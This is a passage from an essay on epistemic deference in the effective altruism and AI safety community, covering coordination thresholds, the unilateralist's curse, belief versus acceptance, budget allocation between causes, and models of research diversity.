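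For other decisions, the chance of doom from AI matters a great deal. Safety researcher Rohin Shah gave the example of preventing pandemics that could cause extinction, which makes a lasting difference only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. That work loses half its value if the chance of doom from AI is 50%, and 99.99% of its value if the chance is 99.99%. Even Ngo's adjustment has a large effect here. Halving a 90% chance of doom to 45% raises the chance of surviving AI from 10% to 55%, which makes the pandemic work five and a half times as valuable.

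Ngo answered that a funder who adopts Yudkowsky's estimate of AI risk should also adopt his pessimism about whether money can reduce it. That pessimism would make AI work look less worthwhile, so moving the whole budget from pandemic prevention to AI might be a mistake even on Yudkowsky's own view.

A member can therefore trust Yudkowsky to point out dangers that others have missed without adopting his estimate of how likely they are. Reading someone's arguments takes a few days and is worthwhile even if most of their ideas turn out to be wrong. Adopting their probabilities can redirect a career or a budget, so it requires evidence that their past probabilities were about right. There is better evidence of this for the superforecasters, but it comes mostly from questions that resolved within a few years, and nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction. Most of the questions from the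 2023 debate will resolve by 2030, and the results will show which group forecast the near future better. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far anyone should then trust that group's forecasts about 2100.

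## Whether acting together requires believing the same thing

People who disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is may still want to work together to prevent one. According to the coordination argument, reducing the risk takes projects that require many people, those projects need shared priorities, and deference is the easiest way to get them. Whether this is a reason to adopt other people's beliefs depends on how much people must agree on to work together.

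### When only the critics speak

Yudkowsky has long thought that people like him are bad at joint efforts. In *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* (2009), he recalls asking several mailing lists for donations to a young nonprofit, which a later edition of the essay identifies as MIRI. Almost immediately, people began posting their reasons for not donating. Some questioned the organisation's mission. Others suggested places it could get money instead, without offering to approach any of them. Meanwhile, donations were coming in, some with enthusiastic notes, but none of the donors posted on the lists, so as far as each of them knew, no one else had given.

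At the synagogue Yudkowsky had to attend when he was younger, members called out their pledges from their seats, and anyone with an objection raised it at another time. He would like rationalists to voice support publicly too, but without silencing critics. He thinks supporters on the mailing lists stayed quiet because everyone else seemed to object, much as people in a cult hide their doubts because everyone else seems to agree.

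One appeal can't show that the objections cost the nonprofit any money, and the critics may have been right about its mission. Calling out pledges also pressures people to give. But the story shows that a project can have many supporters who all believe that hardly anyone else supports it.

Yudkowsky also imagines two groups of soldiers. In one, only the officers understand strategy and the privates follow orders. In the other, everyone understands strategy and has a better idea than the order they were given. If the second group loses, he doubts that it understood war very well, because understanding war includes knowing that an uncoordinated mob gets slaughtered. A soldier who understood this would sometimes carry out an order he considered second best, without having to change his mind about it.

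### A project that needs eight people

Suppose ten people can each work alone and produce something worth 4. They could instead join a project worth 10 to each person who joins, but only if at least eight of them do. If fewer join, the joiners get nothing. Someone who joins needs at least seven of the other nine to join too. If the chance of that is *q*, joining is worth 10*q* on average, which is more than working alone when *q* is above 0.4.

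The table shows what happens if each of the others decides independently.

| Chance that each other person joins | Chance that at least seven of nine join | Average value of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 0.9 |
| 60% | 23% | 2.3 |
| 70% | 46% | 4.6 |
| 80% | 74% | 7.4 |
| 90% | 95% | 9.5 |

At 70% it makes sense to join, and at 60% it doesn't. A small loss of confidence in one another is enough to end the project, even though all ten still believe it would be worth 10 to each of them. If they all stay out, they produce a total of 40 instead of 100.

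They need confidence about what the others will do, and a public commitment can provide it. Suppose each person is 60% likely to join, and then two of the other nine publicly commit and can be trusted to keep their word. Now at least five of the remaining seven have to join, and the chance of that is 42%, which is just enough. A conditional pledge works even better. If each person promises to join only when at least seven others have made the same promise, nobody risks anything by promising.

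Some experimental evidence supports this. An article reposted as *why we are creating common knowledge* quotes a researcher named Thomas on a series of economic games. About 15% of people cooperated when they had private knowledge, meaning they didn't know what the others knew. About 50% cooperated when they had shared knowledge, and 85% when they had common knowledge, where everyone knows that everyone knows. These figures come from a quotation, and a game is much simpler than a career choice, but the differences are large.

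People's beliefs about the project still matter. Someone who thinks it is worth only 6 needs a 67% chance that enough others will join. Someone who thinks it is worth 3 would rather work alone even if everyone else had signed up, and would need something extra, such as a salary, to join. So the group's members have to roughly agree that the project is better than what each of them would do otherwise. Their reasons can differ, and they don't have to agree on the probability of extinction.

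Epistemic deference can also make people more confident that others will join a project. Suppose the other nine all follow the same adviser, who has a 60% chance of backing the project. The chance that enough of them join is then 60%, compared with 23% if they decided separately. This advantage comes from the same correlation that makes their agreement poor evidence. But the adviser could achieve the same result by organising a conditional pledge, without changing anyone's opinions.

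On this model, the claim that reducing AI risk needs large joint projects also seems too broad. Plenty of AI safety work has no threshold. A researcher who finds a flaw in a safety test has produced something useful whatever her colleagues are doing. Other work does have a threshold. A company may refuse to adopt a costly safety standard unless its main rivals do, and an open letter with three signatures gets little attention. Nobody seems to have estimated how much of the movement's work has a threshold, so the claim is true of some projects but unproven for the effort as a whole.

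### The unilateralist's curse

Some actions need only one person, and the danger then is that too many people feel free to take them. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine 20 countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead. One of their real examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

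Suppose an act would be harmful, and each of 20 people has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance that somebody acts. This can happen even if all 20 are careful and well-meaning, because the most optimistic of them decides for everyone.

A thoughtful person can allow for this. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the prize the most, so a sensible bidder offers less than their own estimate. Someone about to act alone should likewise ask why nobody else has. In one version of the model, where each person's estimate of the benefit is typically off by 1, the only person able to act should go ahead if their estimate is above 0. If four people are able to act, each should act only if their own estimate is above 1.

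Few people can do such calculations in real life, so Bostrom and his co-authors also suggest a rule they sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought." People keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. Even an arbitrary version of the rule, in which only the tallest of the 20 people may act, cuts the chance of harm from 64% to 5%. A majority vote cuts it to less than one in a billion.

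The vote works this well only if the voters think independently. If all 20 get their opinion from the same person, they will all be wrong whenever that person is, and the chance of harm goes back up to 5%, the same as if one of them decided alone. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post criticising the paper, gives the example of a population in which 90% follow one guru. Anything the guru supports then has a majority behind it, even if the other 10%, who follow many different teachers, all agree that he is wrong. The commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally." The curse therefore gives people a reason to conform in what they do, but no reason to believe the same thing.

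Scientists have acted together before without having to believe the same thing. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss whether it was safe. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines. During the pause, a biologist who thought the experiments were harmless could keep saying so, as long as she didn't run them. People in AI safety could similarly agree not to publish a technique that some of them consider dangerous, while leaving the others free to argue that it's safe.

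Conformity makes much less sense for choosing what to research. Suppose 20 researchers pursue 20 different ideas, each with an independent 5% chance of working. There is a 64% chance that at least one idea works, compared with 5% if they all pursue the same idea. A bad idea mostly wastes the researcher's own time, while a good one can help everyone. The exceptions are experiments that could harm other people.

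The unilateralist's curse also doesn't justify waiting until everyone agrees. Suppose a project would be good, each of 20 people can veto it, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it to be bad. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is 64%.

Bostrom and his co-authors admit that conformity has a mixed record. Much progress has come from people whose contemporaries disapproved of what they were doing. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. The LessWrong post adds Harriet Tubman and others as examples. It argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and difficulty already discourage people from acting alone, so in most areas a rule of conformity would only slow progress further. But these examples don't show how often acting alone turns out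 well, because people remember the successes better than the failures.

Ellsberg's case also breaks the model's assumption that everyone wants the same outcome, because many of the officials who kept quiet had taken part in what the papers revealed. One reader of the LessWrong post thought the model fits effective altruists better than most groups, since similar ideas of the common good drew them together. Even so, the people who run an organisation are poor judges of whether someone should publicly criticise it. One person can criticise alone, so a leader could misuse the idea of the curse to discourage criticism. A mistaken criticism usually does far less lasting damage than a released rabbit, because other people can answer it.

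### Open authority

In large organisations, people usually coordinate through authority. Cotton-Barratt thinks that effective altruists are reluctant to use it because they admire people who think for themselves and follow their own conscience. He predicts in *Deferring* that such a community will still need to coordinate, and will use social pressure to make people believe the same things. He thinks this pressure coordinates people less well than authority would and damages their judgement more.

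People can share a belief and still fail to coordinate. Suppose the ten people now have two projects to choose from, which they all consider equally good, and each project still needs eight people. If everyone picks by tossing a coin, the chance that either project gets eight is about 11%. Although they agree on the merits of both projects, they need someone to say which one to join.

In a footnote, Cotton-Barratt says that a group with both shared beliefs and authority coordinates better than one with shared beliefs alone. He allows that a group with good authority might coordinate better still if its members also believed the same things, but guesses that the harm to their judgement would outweigh the benefit. So he doesn't claim to know that authority alone works better than shared beliefs alone. He offers no data on either point.

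Some readers disliked the proposal. One found it "tone-deaf, indeed chilling" at a time when a lot of money was entering the movement and its central organisations seemed to be pushing one set of priorities. The reader thought it sounded like an elite asking members to see the truth and obey their leaders. Cotton-Barratt replied that he wanted to prevent exactly this by separating obedience from belief. When pressed on who could work without believing, he said he was fine with junior operations staff at an AI organisation having no faith in its research agenda. He expected senior technical staff to have more faith in it, though they might think a different agenda slightly better.

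Another reader was particularly uncomfortable with applying the idea to people who build the movement. That worry seems reasonable. A software engineer can write good code while doubting the plan, but a recruiter with the same doubts has to persuade students of something she doesn't believe, and they may take her apparent confidence as evidence.

Deferring to an authority also works badly when the two people can't tell each other enough. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, Aditi would make a better decision than Sarah if Aditi knew what Sarah knows. But Sarah may have too much to explain, or Aditi's answer may need too much detail, and then Sarah would do better to decide for herself. Deferring works even worse if Sarah has only read an article by Aditi and is guessing what Aditi would say. Much of the deference in the movement is probably like this, since most members have never talked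 to the people whose views they follow.

The movement has no leader, and creating an authority would take negotiation. Epistemic deference is probably the easiest way to get shared priorities, because a newcomer can read a few posts and adopt the usual ones in a weekend. But the group loses independent judgement, and nobody accounts for that loss. Organisations could also coordinate without a leader by using conditional pledges. For example, ten organisations could agree to adopt a common reporting standard once eight of them have signed. That would take longer to arrange, but each organisation could keep its own view of how dangerous AI is.

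### Accepting a claim without believing it

Under open authority, people are asked to act on claims they may not believe. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), L. Jonathan Cohen calls this attitude *acceptance* and distinguishes it from belief, which involves feeling that a claim is true. To accept a claim is to make it one's policy to reason and act from it for some purpose, whether or not it feels true. Cohen asks whether a jury's verdict should express what the jurors believe or accept. A juror might privately suspect that the defendant did it, but accept that he is innocent because the prosecution hasn't proved its case.

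People can choose what to accept, but they can't simply choose what to believe. Alston points out in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith* that he can't decide to believe that a particular baseball team will win the league. At most he can slowly influence some of his beliefs, for example by reading only the arguments on one side. This supports Cotton-Barratt's claim about damaged judgement. An employee with doubts can honestly comply if her employer demands acceptance, but if the employer demands belief, she can only pretend or try to talk herself into it.

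Acceptance can also be limited to one part of a person's life. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one setting and not in another, and that this is neither belief nor mere pretence. He connects this to planning. People settle some matters in advance and reason from there because, as he notes in a 1999 reprint of the essay, they have limited time and need to coordinate. Suppose a research team plans on AGI arriving by 2030, and one of its engineers privately gives that a 20% chance. She can choose experiments that will be finished by 2030 while still using her own estimate outside work and paying into her pension.

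Cotton-Barratt recommends something similar for events. Workshop organisers could announce that everyone will discuss how to prepare for a nuclear war in 2025, and make working from that assumption a condition of entry, without pressing anyone to think such a war is likely.

People can't accept just anything, though. Alston imagines captaining a football team's defence. He thinks the other side will probably send a runner up the middle, so he positions his players for that, although he is far from sure. He couldn't accept that they would do something he considered out of the question. He also thinks acceptance takes a more positive attitude than a working assumption does. A working assumption is probably enough for most joint projects, but someone who finds it absurd will struggle to make good decisions with it.

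### Can people keep the two apart?

Even if acceptance is possible, it may not last, or people may work less hard without belief. Alston expects a firm believer to act with more confidence and less hesitation than someone who merely accepts the same claim. Suppose half-hearted work reduces the value of the ten-person project from 10 to 7 for each joiner. People would then need a 57% chance that enough others will join. If each person is 70% likely to join, that chance is only 46%, so the group would no longer go ahead.

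Effort can also come from sources other than belief. Cotton-Barratt thinks people can take professional pride in doing a job well without agreeing with the agenda behind it, as many people outside the movement do. Yudkowsky suggests that people who already support a cause often lack energy, and that hearing others support it helps. A funder could test how much belief matters by comparing the work of believers and doubters in similar jobs. The difference would probably be largest where managers can't easily check the work, such as choosing which research questions to pursue.

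Employers may also prefer believers. Cotton-Barratt mentions the worry that people who don't believe in a plan will follow it reluctantly while trying to steer their boss towards another. An employer with two equally skilled applicants could reasonably choose the one who seems less likely to do this. But if every employer does so, applicants will learn to hide their doubts, and the pressure on beliefs would return without anyone intending it. Some bosses apply this pressure openly by telling staff that a colleague who doubts some claim could make it harder for the team to work together.

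People may also come to believe what they at first only accepted. An engineer who has spent five years planning around 2030 and defending that date to visitors may forget that she once gave it a 20% chance. Cotton-Barratt thinks people often turn operating assumptions into beliefs by accident, especially when they don't keep track of why they hold those assumptions. He recommends that employees tell their boss when they follow an instruction but would have chosen something else. The boss may just say "cool", or may realise that the employee needs to understand the reasons or that the instruction needs rethinking.

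Nobody appears to have measured how often assumptions harden like this. An organisation could ask staff for their private estimates when they join and again each year, and ask the same questions of applicants it narrowly rejected. If only the staff moved towards the organisation's assumption, that would be a warning sign but not proof, since they may also have seen better evidence.

### Should people with weaker projects defer more?

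Some members think the movement defers too little. They believe many people are working on projects that do much less good than the best ones, and that most of them would do more good if they switched to something closer to the consensus. A person could switch without changing her beliefs, so this argument can hold even if everything above about acceptance is right.

Suppose Leila values her own project at 6 and the one the consensus favors at 3, while the consensus view reverses those values. Switching would gain her 3 if the consensus is right and lose her 3 if she is. So she should switch if she thinks the consensus is more likely to be right than she is. If she gives the consensus a 60% chance of being right, she would gain 0.6 on average by switching, and at 40% she would lose 0.6.

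Her project is weaker only by the consensus ranking, so her critics need a separate reason to trust that ranking, such as a record of good predictions or arguments she can check. They may have one, and if experienced people have spent years on a question she has thought about for a week, she should at least suspect that she has missed something. She has less reason to defer where the ranking depends on values, such as how much animals or future generations count, since years of research don't make someone an authority on those. Following the consensus also doesn't always mean joining a large organisation, because the movement has often encouraged people to start new ones.

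If Leila does switch, she should say that she is following the consensus, so that nobody counts her choice as independent support for it.

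## How far a movement should concentrate on one problem

Even if everyone in the movement agreed that AI was the most important problem, it wouldn't follow that everyone should work on it. The first people to work on a problem usually take the easiest and most useful tasks, so each extra person tends to achieve less than the one before. Eventually the next person would do more good by working on a less important problem.

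### Dividing a budget

Suppose a movement has to divide its budget between AI and pandemics, and AI is twice as important. Returns follow a square root, so four times the money does twice as much good. If a share *x* of the budget goes to AI, the total good is

2√*x* + √(1 − *x*).

This is highest when *x* is 0.8. The table compares this split with other splits of the budget, and shows what happens if the movement has the ranking backwards and pandemics are twice as important as AI.

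| AI : pandemics | Ranking is right | Ranking is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 : 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 80 : 20 | 2.24 | 1.79 |
| 50 : 50 | 2.12 | 2.12 |

The 80:20 split beats full concentration even if the ranking is right. If the ranking is reversed, the 80:20 split still achieves 80% of the best possible result, while full concentration achieves 45%. If a movement thought there was a 20% chance that its ranking was reversed, it would do best with a split of about 69:31.

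Someone who thinks AI is ten times as important would give it about 99% of the budget, because with square-root returns the best shares are proportional to the squares of the two problems' importance. If AI is really only twice as important, that split still yields 2.09, or 93% of the best possible. In this model, a movement can adopt someone else's badly exaggerated view of AI's importance and lose little, as long as AI really is the more important problem.

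The case for splitting money between problems is weaker if returns rise with scale, as they might for a project that needs a critical mass of people. Suppose twice the money does four times as much good. Putting everything into AI then yields 2.00, while an 80:20 split yields 1.32. Putting everything into AI is still better if the ranking is reversed, by 1.00 to 0.72, because a split leaves neither problem with enough money.

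The best split also depends on what outsiders spend. With square-root returns, if governments already spend a quarter of the movement's whole budget on pandemics, the movement should put everything into AI, since pandemics already have their share. If outsiders instead spend as much as the movement's whole budget on AI, the movement should give 60% of its money to AI and 40% to pandemics. If they spend four times the movement's budget on AI, all of the movement's money should go to pandemics.

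### Why researchers should try different ideas

A movement can split its work 80:20 without anyone dividing their own time. Out of 100 people, 80 could work on AI and 20 on pandemics, even if all 100 agree that AI matters more. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) showed that scientists working on a single question can face the same choice about how to divide people among approaches.

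He imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that an individual chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so each sensibly chooses X-rays. The chemists are still working on the problem, and none of them has tried the other method.

In one version of his model, the chance that a method succeeds with *n* people working on it is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is its chance of success with unlimited workers and *k* is how quickly extra workers help. For simplicity, Kitcher assumes that at most one of the methods will work. As an invented example, suppose there are ten chemists, *p* is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for toy models, and *k* is 0.3 for both. If all ten use X-rays, they have a 57% chance of finding the structure. If six use X-rays and four build models, they have a 71%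 chance.

Dividing the work is worthwhile when there are plenty of workers, when adding people to each method quickly improves its results, or when the methods are about equally promising. Kitcher also considers methods that make little progress until enough people work on them. If it would take the whole community to get the most out of one method, everyone should work on the better one.

He considers whether the puzzle disappears once we separate believing a theory from pursuing it. All the chemists could believe that X-rays are more promising while some of them build models. But someone who cares only about finding the truth for herself would still choose X-rays. Building models makes sense for her only if she cares whether the community succeeds, or if she has some other incentive.

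Ambition can provide one. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer. With the numbers above, when all ten chemists use the same method, each has a 5.7% chance of winning. The first to switch to building models raises her chance to 7.8%. A second will follow her, but a third won't. The community ends up split 8:2, with a 68% chance of success, even though each chemist was only trying to win the prize.

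The prize doesn't work if a method needs a critical mass of researchers, because one who switches to it alone achieves nothing. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. In AI safety, a large funder could do the same by paying several people to start on a neglected idea together. But if researchers expect the funder to reward familiar work, the same self-interest that spread the chemists across different methods will lead them to crowd into that work.

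Kitcher's argument applies more directly to research directions within AI safety than to the choice between AI and other causes. The chemists in his example all want to find the same structure, and it doesn't matter which of them does, but a movement that neglects pandemics can't make up for it by succeeding at AI. The reason to split a budget between causes is diminishing returns, whereas the chemists also gain from hedging against a method that may never work.

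### Can a group know too much too soon?

Researchers may abandon a good idea because they share their results. In Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, four medical researchers each choose between an old treatment they understand well and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one.

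The new treatment is better, but both tests happen to point slightly the other way. Once all four have seen both results, even the most optimistic has dropped from 66% to 46%. Nobody tests the new treatment again, so nobody finds out about the mistake. The chance of this is 16%. If the optimist had seen only her own result, she would have dropped only to 56% and run another test.

Sharing the evidence fixed the problem in the cascade described earlier, but here the researchers share all their evidence and still go wrong, because what they learn depends on what they choose to work on.

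Zollman tested the idea with computer simulations of a larger model, which the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal had developed. It runs as follows:

1. The old treatment works 50% of the time, and everyone knows this. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the researchers know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%.
2. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief that the new treatment is better.
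3. In each round, everyone uses the treatment they think is better on 1,000 patients.
4. They see their own results and those of the people they are connected to, and update their beliefs by the rules of probability.
5. The rounds continue until everyone has given up on the new treatment or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

He compared three ways of connecting people. In a ring, each person sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel is a ring in which one person exchanges results with everybody. In a complete network, everyone sees everything. Over 10,000 runs at each size, the ring found the better treatment most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The complete network was the fastest, followed by the wheel and then the ring.

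A ring protects the group because unlucky results reach only a few people, and the others keep testing. When Zollman simulated every possible network of up to six people, the best predictor of success was how few of the possible connections existed. It made no clear difference whether some people had far more connections than others. If this holds for the movement, having a famous researcher at the centre does less harm than having many links between everyone else. But people in the model exchange only data, so it leaves out the opinions that a famous researcher also passes on.

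The effect turned out to be fragile when Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the simulations with a wider range of numbers (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). With ten researchers, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. It also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring was right every time and the complete network 99.12% of the time. On average, the complete network reached the right answer in 20 rounds and the ring in 1,977.

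So sharing less helps only when the question is hard, which in this model means the options are nearly equal, the group is small and each round brings little data. *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (Pöyhönen 2017) used a different kind of model and also found that diversity helps only on sufficiently difficult problems. Rosenstock and colleagues cite an experiment with people in which less connected groups seemed to do better at the harder searches.

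AI safety may be such a case, because the field is small and researchers often can't tell quickly whether an approach to controlling a superintelligent system is any good. But nobody knows which numbers in the model would match a real field, and Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that people should worry somewhat less about the effect than the early results suggested. In other versions of the model, groups that share more do better. This happens when researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse, and also when some members are biased and only want to persuade others.

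Rosenstock and colleagues also find it odd to respond to a shortage of data by hiding some of it. They suggest that some researchers keep investigating an unpopular option, or that the field demand more evidence before dropping one. Either would help keep a good idea from being dropped because of unlucky early results, while letting everyone use all the data.

The history of stomach ulcers suggests how valuable it could be to fund a few people who doubt the prevailing view. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacterium well. Most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers and studied acid instead. Robin Warren observed the bacterium in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that it causes most ulcers.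 A few funded doubters using a different stain might have found it decades earlier.

Stubbornness can also delay agreement on a theory that works, so a community needs its doubters to hold out for a while and then give in. Wu and O'Connor (2023) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that anything that keeps researchers diverse can cause this delay. In simulations where researchers were both stubborn and poorly informed, many groups still hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds.

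### How much time is there?

A movement that expects AGI soon has less time to wait for a more reliable answer. If each round of the 100-person simulation took a month, the complete network would settle the question in under two years and the ring in about 165 years. Someone who thinks AGI has an even chance of arriving within five years might reasonably accept a slightly higher risk of error to get an answer in time.

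Members of a movement may believe that time is short only because others in it do. If so, one person's mistaken forecast could lead the whole movement to stop exploring, and the people most likely to notice the mistake would be among those who had stopped. A movement should therefore demand better evidence for a short timeline when it uses that timeline as a reason to agree quickly.

Even forecasters known for short timelines allow for longer ones. One forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% later. Suppose a project pays off only in early 2033, when the next term ends, and is worthless if AI has already transformed the world. On his numbers, it has a 37% chance of being in time. It would be better than a quick project of certain value if its payoff did at least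 2.7 times as much good. Training a new generation of researchers or founding an institute might do that much good.

Some researchers would still concentrate on the next few years. They argue that the danger is greater if AI comes soon, that it is easier to plan for a world much like today's, and that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AI takes longer. The last claim probably holds for AI model tests that companies can keep improving, but it is less convincing for a campaign designed around the current government.

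### Giving members different roles

One proposal from within the movement would have members defer to different degrees depending on their role. It describes three:

- *Decision-makers* allocate money or people. They need the most accurate beliefs they can get, so they should defer whenever someone else probably knows better.
- *Experts* supply beliefs for others to use. They should be reluctant to adopt other people's opinions, even those of fellow experts, so that their forecasts add something new.
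- *Explorers* look for ideas that nobody has had. They should seek out neglected approaches, even if their beliefs become less accurate as a result.

Suppose a grantmaker, a forecaster and a researcher all hear that most of their colleagues have given up on an approach to AI safety. The grantmaker should count that against funding it. The forecaster should examine the approach and report her own view of it. The researcher might take it up because nobody else is working on it. All three can be acting sensibly, as long as outsiders don't treat the grantmaker's choice as an independent judgement or the researcher's enthusiasm as a forecast.

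This proposal fits the models well, since it gives the group some of Kitcher's model-builders without asking everyone to ignore the majority. It also answers part of the trap argument, because borrowed beliefs do little damage if others don't defer to the people who hold them. Its author thought the movement was already doing surprisingly well, because junior members defer to senior ones, while senior ones gain status by being different.

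In practice the roles overlap. A senior employee of a funder may publish forecasts that hundreds of people rely on and also decide which forecasters get grants. According to the proposal, nobody fills only one role, and people probably can't keep their independent impressions separate for long from what they have heard. Experts on existential risk are also a self-selected group, which may bias their advice to decision-makers. Explorers also need funding, so grantmakers who defer to the consensus, as proposed, must still set aside money for work that is unpromising according to that consensus.

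### Two organisations that chose AI

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, taught workshops on clear thinking to people with many different goals. In December 2016 it announced that it would focus on AI safety and on the fairly small group of people tackling existential risk. It said these efforts were limited more by how well people thought together than by how many supported them. It didn't want to spread a belief in AI safety without the reasons for it.

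Some supporters had valued CFAR's neutrality between causes. A teacher who doesn't mind what her students conclude can help them test any argument, but one who hopes they will go into AI safety has a reason to question the arguments for it less closely, even if she tries not to. The announcement identified the problem of people taking their beliefs from others, but it may also have made CFAR's workshops a less trustworthy remedy.

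CFAR went on to run workshops with MIRI on AI risk for computer scientists. It stopped its regular workshops for about five years from 2020, then announced new ones in 2025. Because of the pandemic, it is hard to tell whether the change of focus contributed to that gap. Nobody appears to have compared the reasoning or careers of people who attended before and after 2016, so it is unknown whether the change worked.

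80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has introduced many people to effective altruism. In 2025 it announced that it would put most of its new effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It thought that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, that too few people were working on the risks, and that most of the best career opportunities now involved AI. It kept its older articles on other causes online.

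One objection is that newcomers who care about global health or animals may no longer feel the advice is for them. Another is that a career adviser influences what thousands of people work on, so a mistake about AI would spread much further than the same mistake at a research group. The budget model gives some support to both objections. An organisation can put everything into AI without unbalancing the movement if others cover the remaining causes, and Probably Good, another career adviser, covers a wider range. But it is smaller and less well known, and it can't immediately replace the attention 80,000 Hours used to give those causes.

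After the change, 80,000 Hours reached a large new audience, and its video about AI 2027, a scenario in which AI development quickly gets out of control, drew millions of views. View counts don't measure how many people changed careers, or how many would have taken up other valuable work under the old approach. 80,000 Hours could find out by tracking what its users do and comparing them with similar people who started reading before 2025. It would also help to say what evidence about timelines would make the organisation broaden its focus again.

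### Should effective altruists spend more on AI?

Supporters of more spending argue that a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade is enough to justify the movement's current effort, since the stakes are so high and effective altruists have only a few hundred million dollars a year. They think this argument holds even without expert agreement. In a 2025 survey of AI researchers, 76% thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, but many of those who answered "unlikely" could still have put the chance above 10%. The survey didn't ask for a percentage, so we can't tell whether they did. AI has also improved a great deal since the survey.

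Critics reply that a 10% chance can't settle the question alone, because the answer also depends on how likely other catastrophes are, how well civilisation would recover from them and how much good the money would do elsewhere. If a war or pandemic could do nearly as much lasting damage as extinction, AI might already be getting too much money.

They add that some AI safety spending may do harm. Some people in the movement supported an AI company, hoping it would be careful, while others fund campaigns to pause AI development. It is hard to believe that both helped. A pause could also delay medical research and economic growth, which would be a serious harm if the systems it stopped weren't dangerous. The budget model leaves this out because in it, money always does at least some good.

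Even people who want AI to remain the top priority disagree about what work to fund. Some think the field spends too much on solving alignment and too little on slowing AI down, since alignment is less likely to be solved in time if advanced AI arrives soon. Others would spend more on making the future good if humanity survives. A larger AI budget could fund all of these, or more of what most people in the field already do.

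The 10% argument supports the movement's current spending better than it supports an increase. If the good done grows with the square root of total spending, the next dollar does half as much good once spending has quadrupled. That total includes money from outside the movement, which may grow quickly as shareholders in AI companies start to give away their wealth. If it does, effective altruists could still rank AI first and have good reason to put more of their own money into other problems, or into the parts of AI safety that the new donors neglect.

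## What deference appears to have cost

Critics blame deference for two of the movement's mistakes. One was to spend years on technical research while doing little to persuade governments or the public. The other concerns AI timelines. In 2020 the movement's best-known forecast put the arrival of advanced AI around 2050, and now much of the movement plans for AGI within a decade. Deference did harm in either case only if the choice was a mistake, people made it because they were following others, and they had a better option at the time.

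### Much research and little persuasion

In *The problem of graceful deference*, TsviBT argues that people working to prevent an AI catastrophe put too much into technical research and too little into "social victory", meaning convincing everyone not to build AGI. He traces this to Yudkowsky's early influence but doesn't blame him alone, and considers him the best strategic thinker on the subject. He calls the outcome a "distributed correlated failure", in which many people made the same mistake because they were following the same person.

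TsviBT's own move into decision theory is one example, but one person's account can't explain a whole field. Ignoring policy was also a common complaint in *Big Picture AI Safety*. Three of McLean's 17 interviewees thought the field had underestimated what it could achieve through legislation or public support, but the reasons they gave had little to do with deference. Jamie Bernardi pointed to rationalists' mistrust of governments and their dislike of "consensus views". Holly Elmore suspected that researchers wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work.

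People who loved mathematics and distrusted governments would probably have chosen technical research whatever Yudkowsky advised. He may still have influenced the field's direction by attracting so many of them, but that would be a selection effect rather than deference.

### Could people have judged for themselves?

Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer on decision theory, objected that Yudkowsky's mistakes were obvious at the time. According to Dai, Yudkowsky planned to win by building safe AI first and worried too little that this would inspire others to race. Yudkowsky thought a small team could win even while solving the safety problems that its rivals ignored, and he expected faster progress on those problems than anyone has made. Dai had argued against these views years earlier. He also thought Yudkowsky wrote so confidently that readers deferred to him too much, and he concluded that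 anyone planning a career in AI safety could have become an expert on such questions first.

TsviBT replied that becoming an expert on even one of them would take a career, and that he was "just a kid" when he started. Dai pointed out that Yudkowsky had also been young and had started from scratch, whereas later researchers could build on his writing.

Dai's old posts show that the objections were available, but not that a newcomer could have recognised them as correct. A student in 2016 had to choose between Yudkowsky and many critics, and picking the right critic is much easier in hindsight. But knowing that a serious thinker disagreed was enough reason for her to want some people to try another strategy, even if she hadn't settled who was right.

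Dai also asked why people hadn't refused to defer. TsviBT blamed youth and the human desire to stay in step with one's tribe. He said that being paid by an organisation Yudkowsky had founded played no part, and had made him feel more obliged to think for himself.

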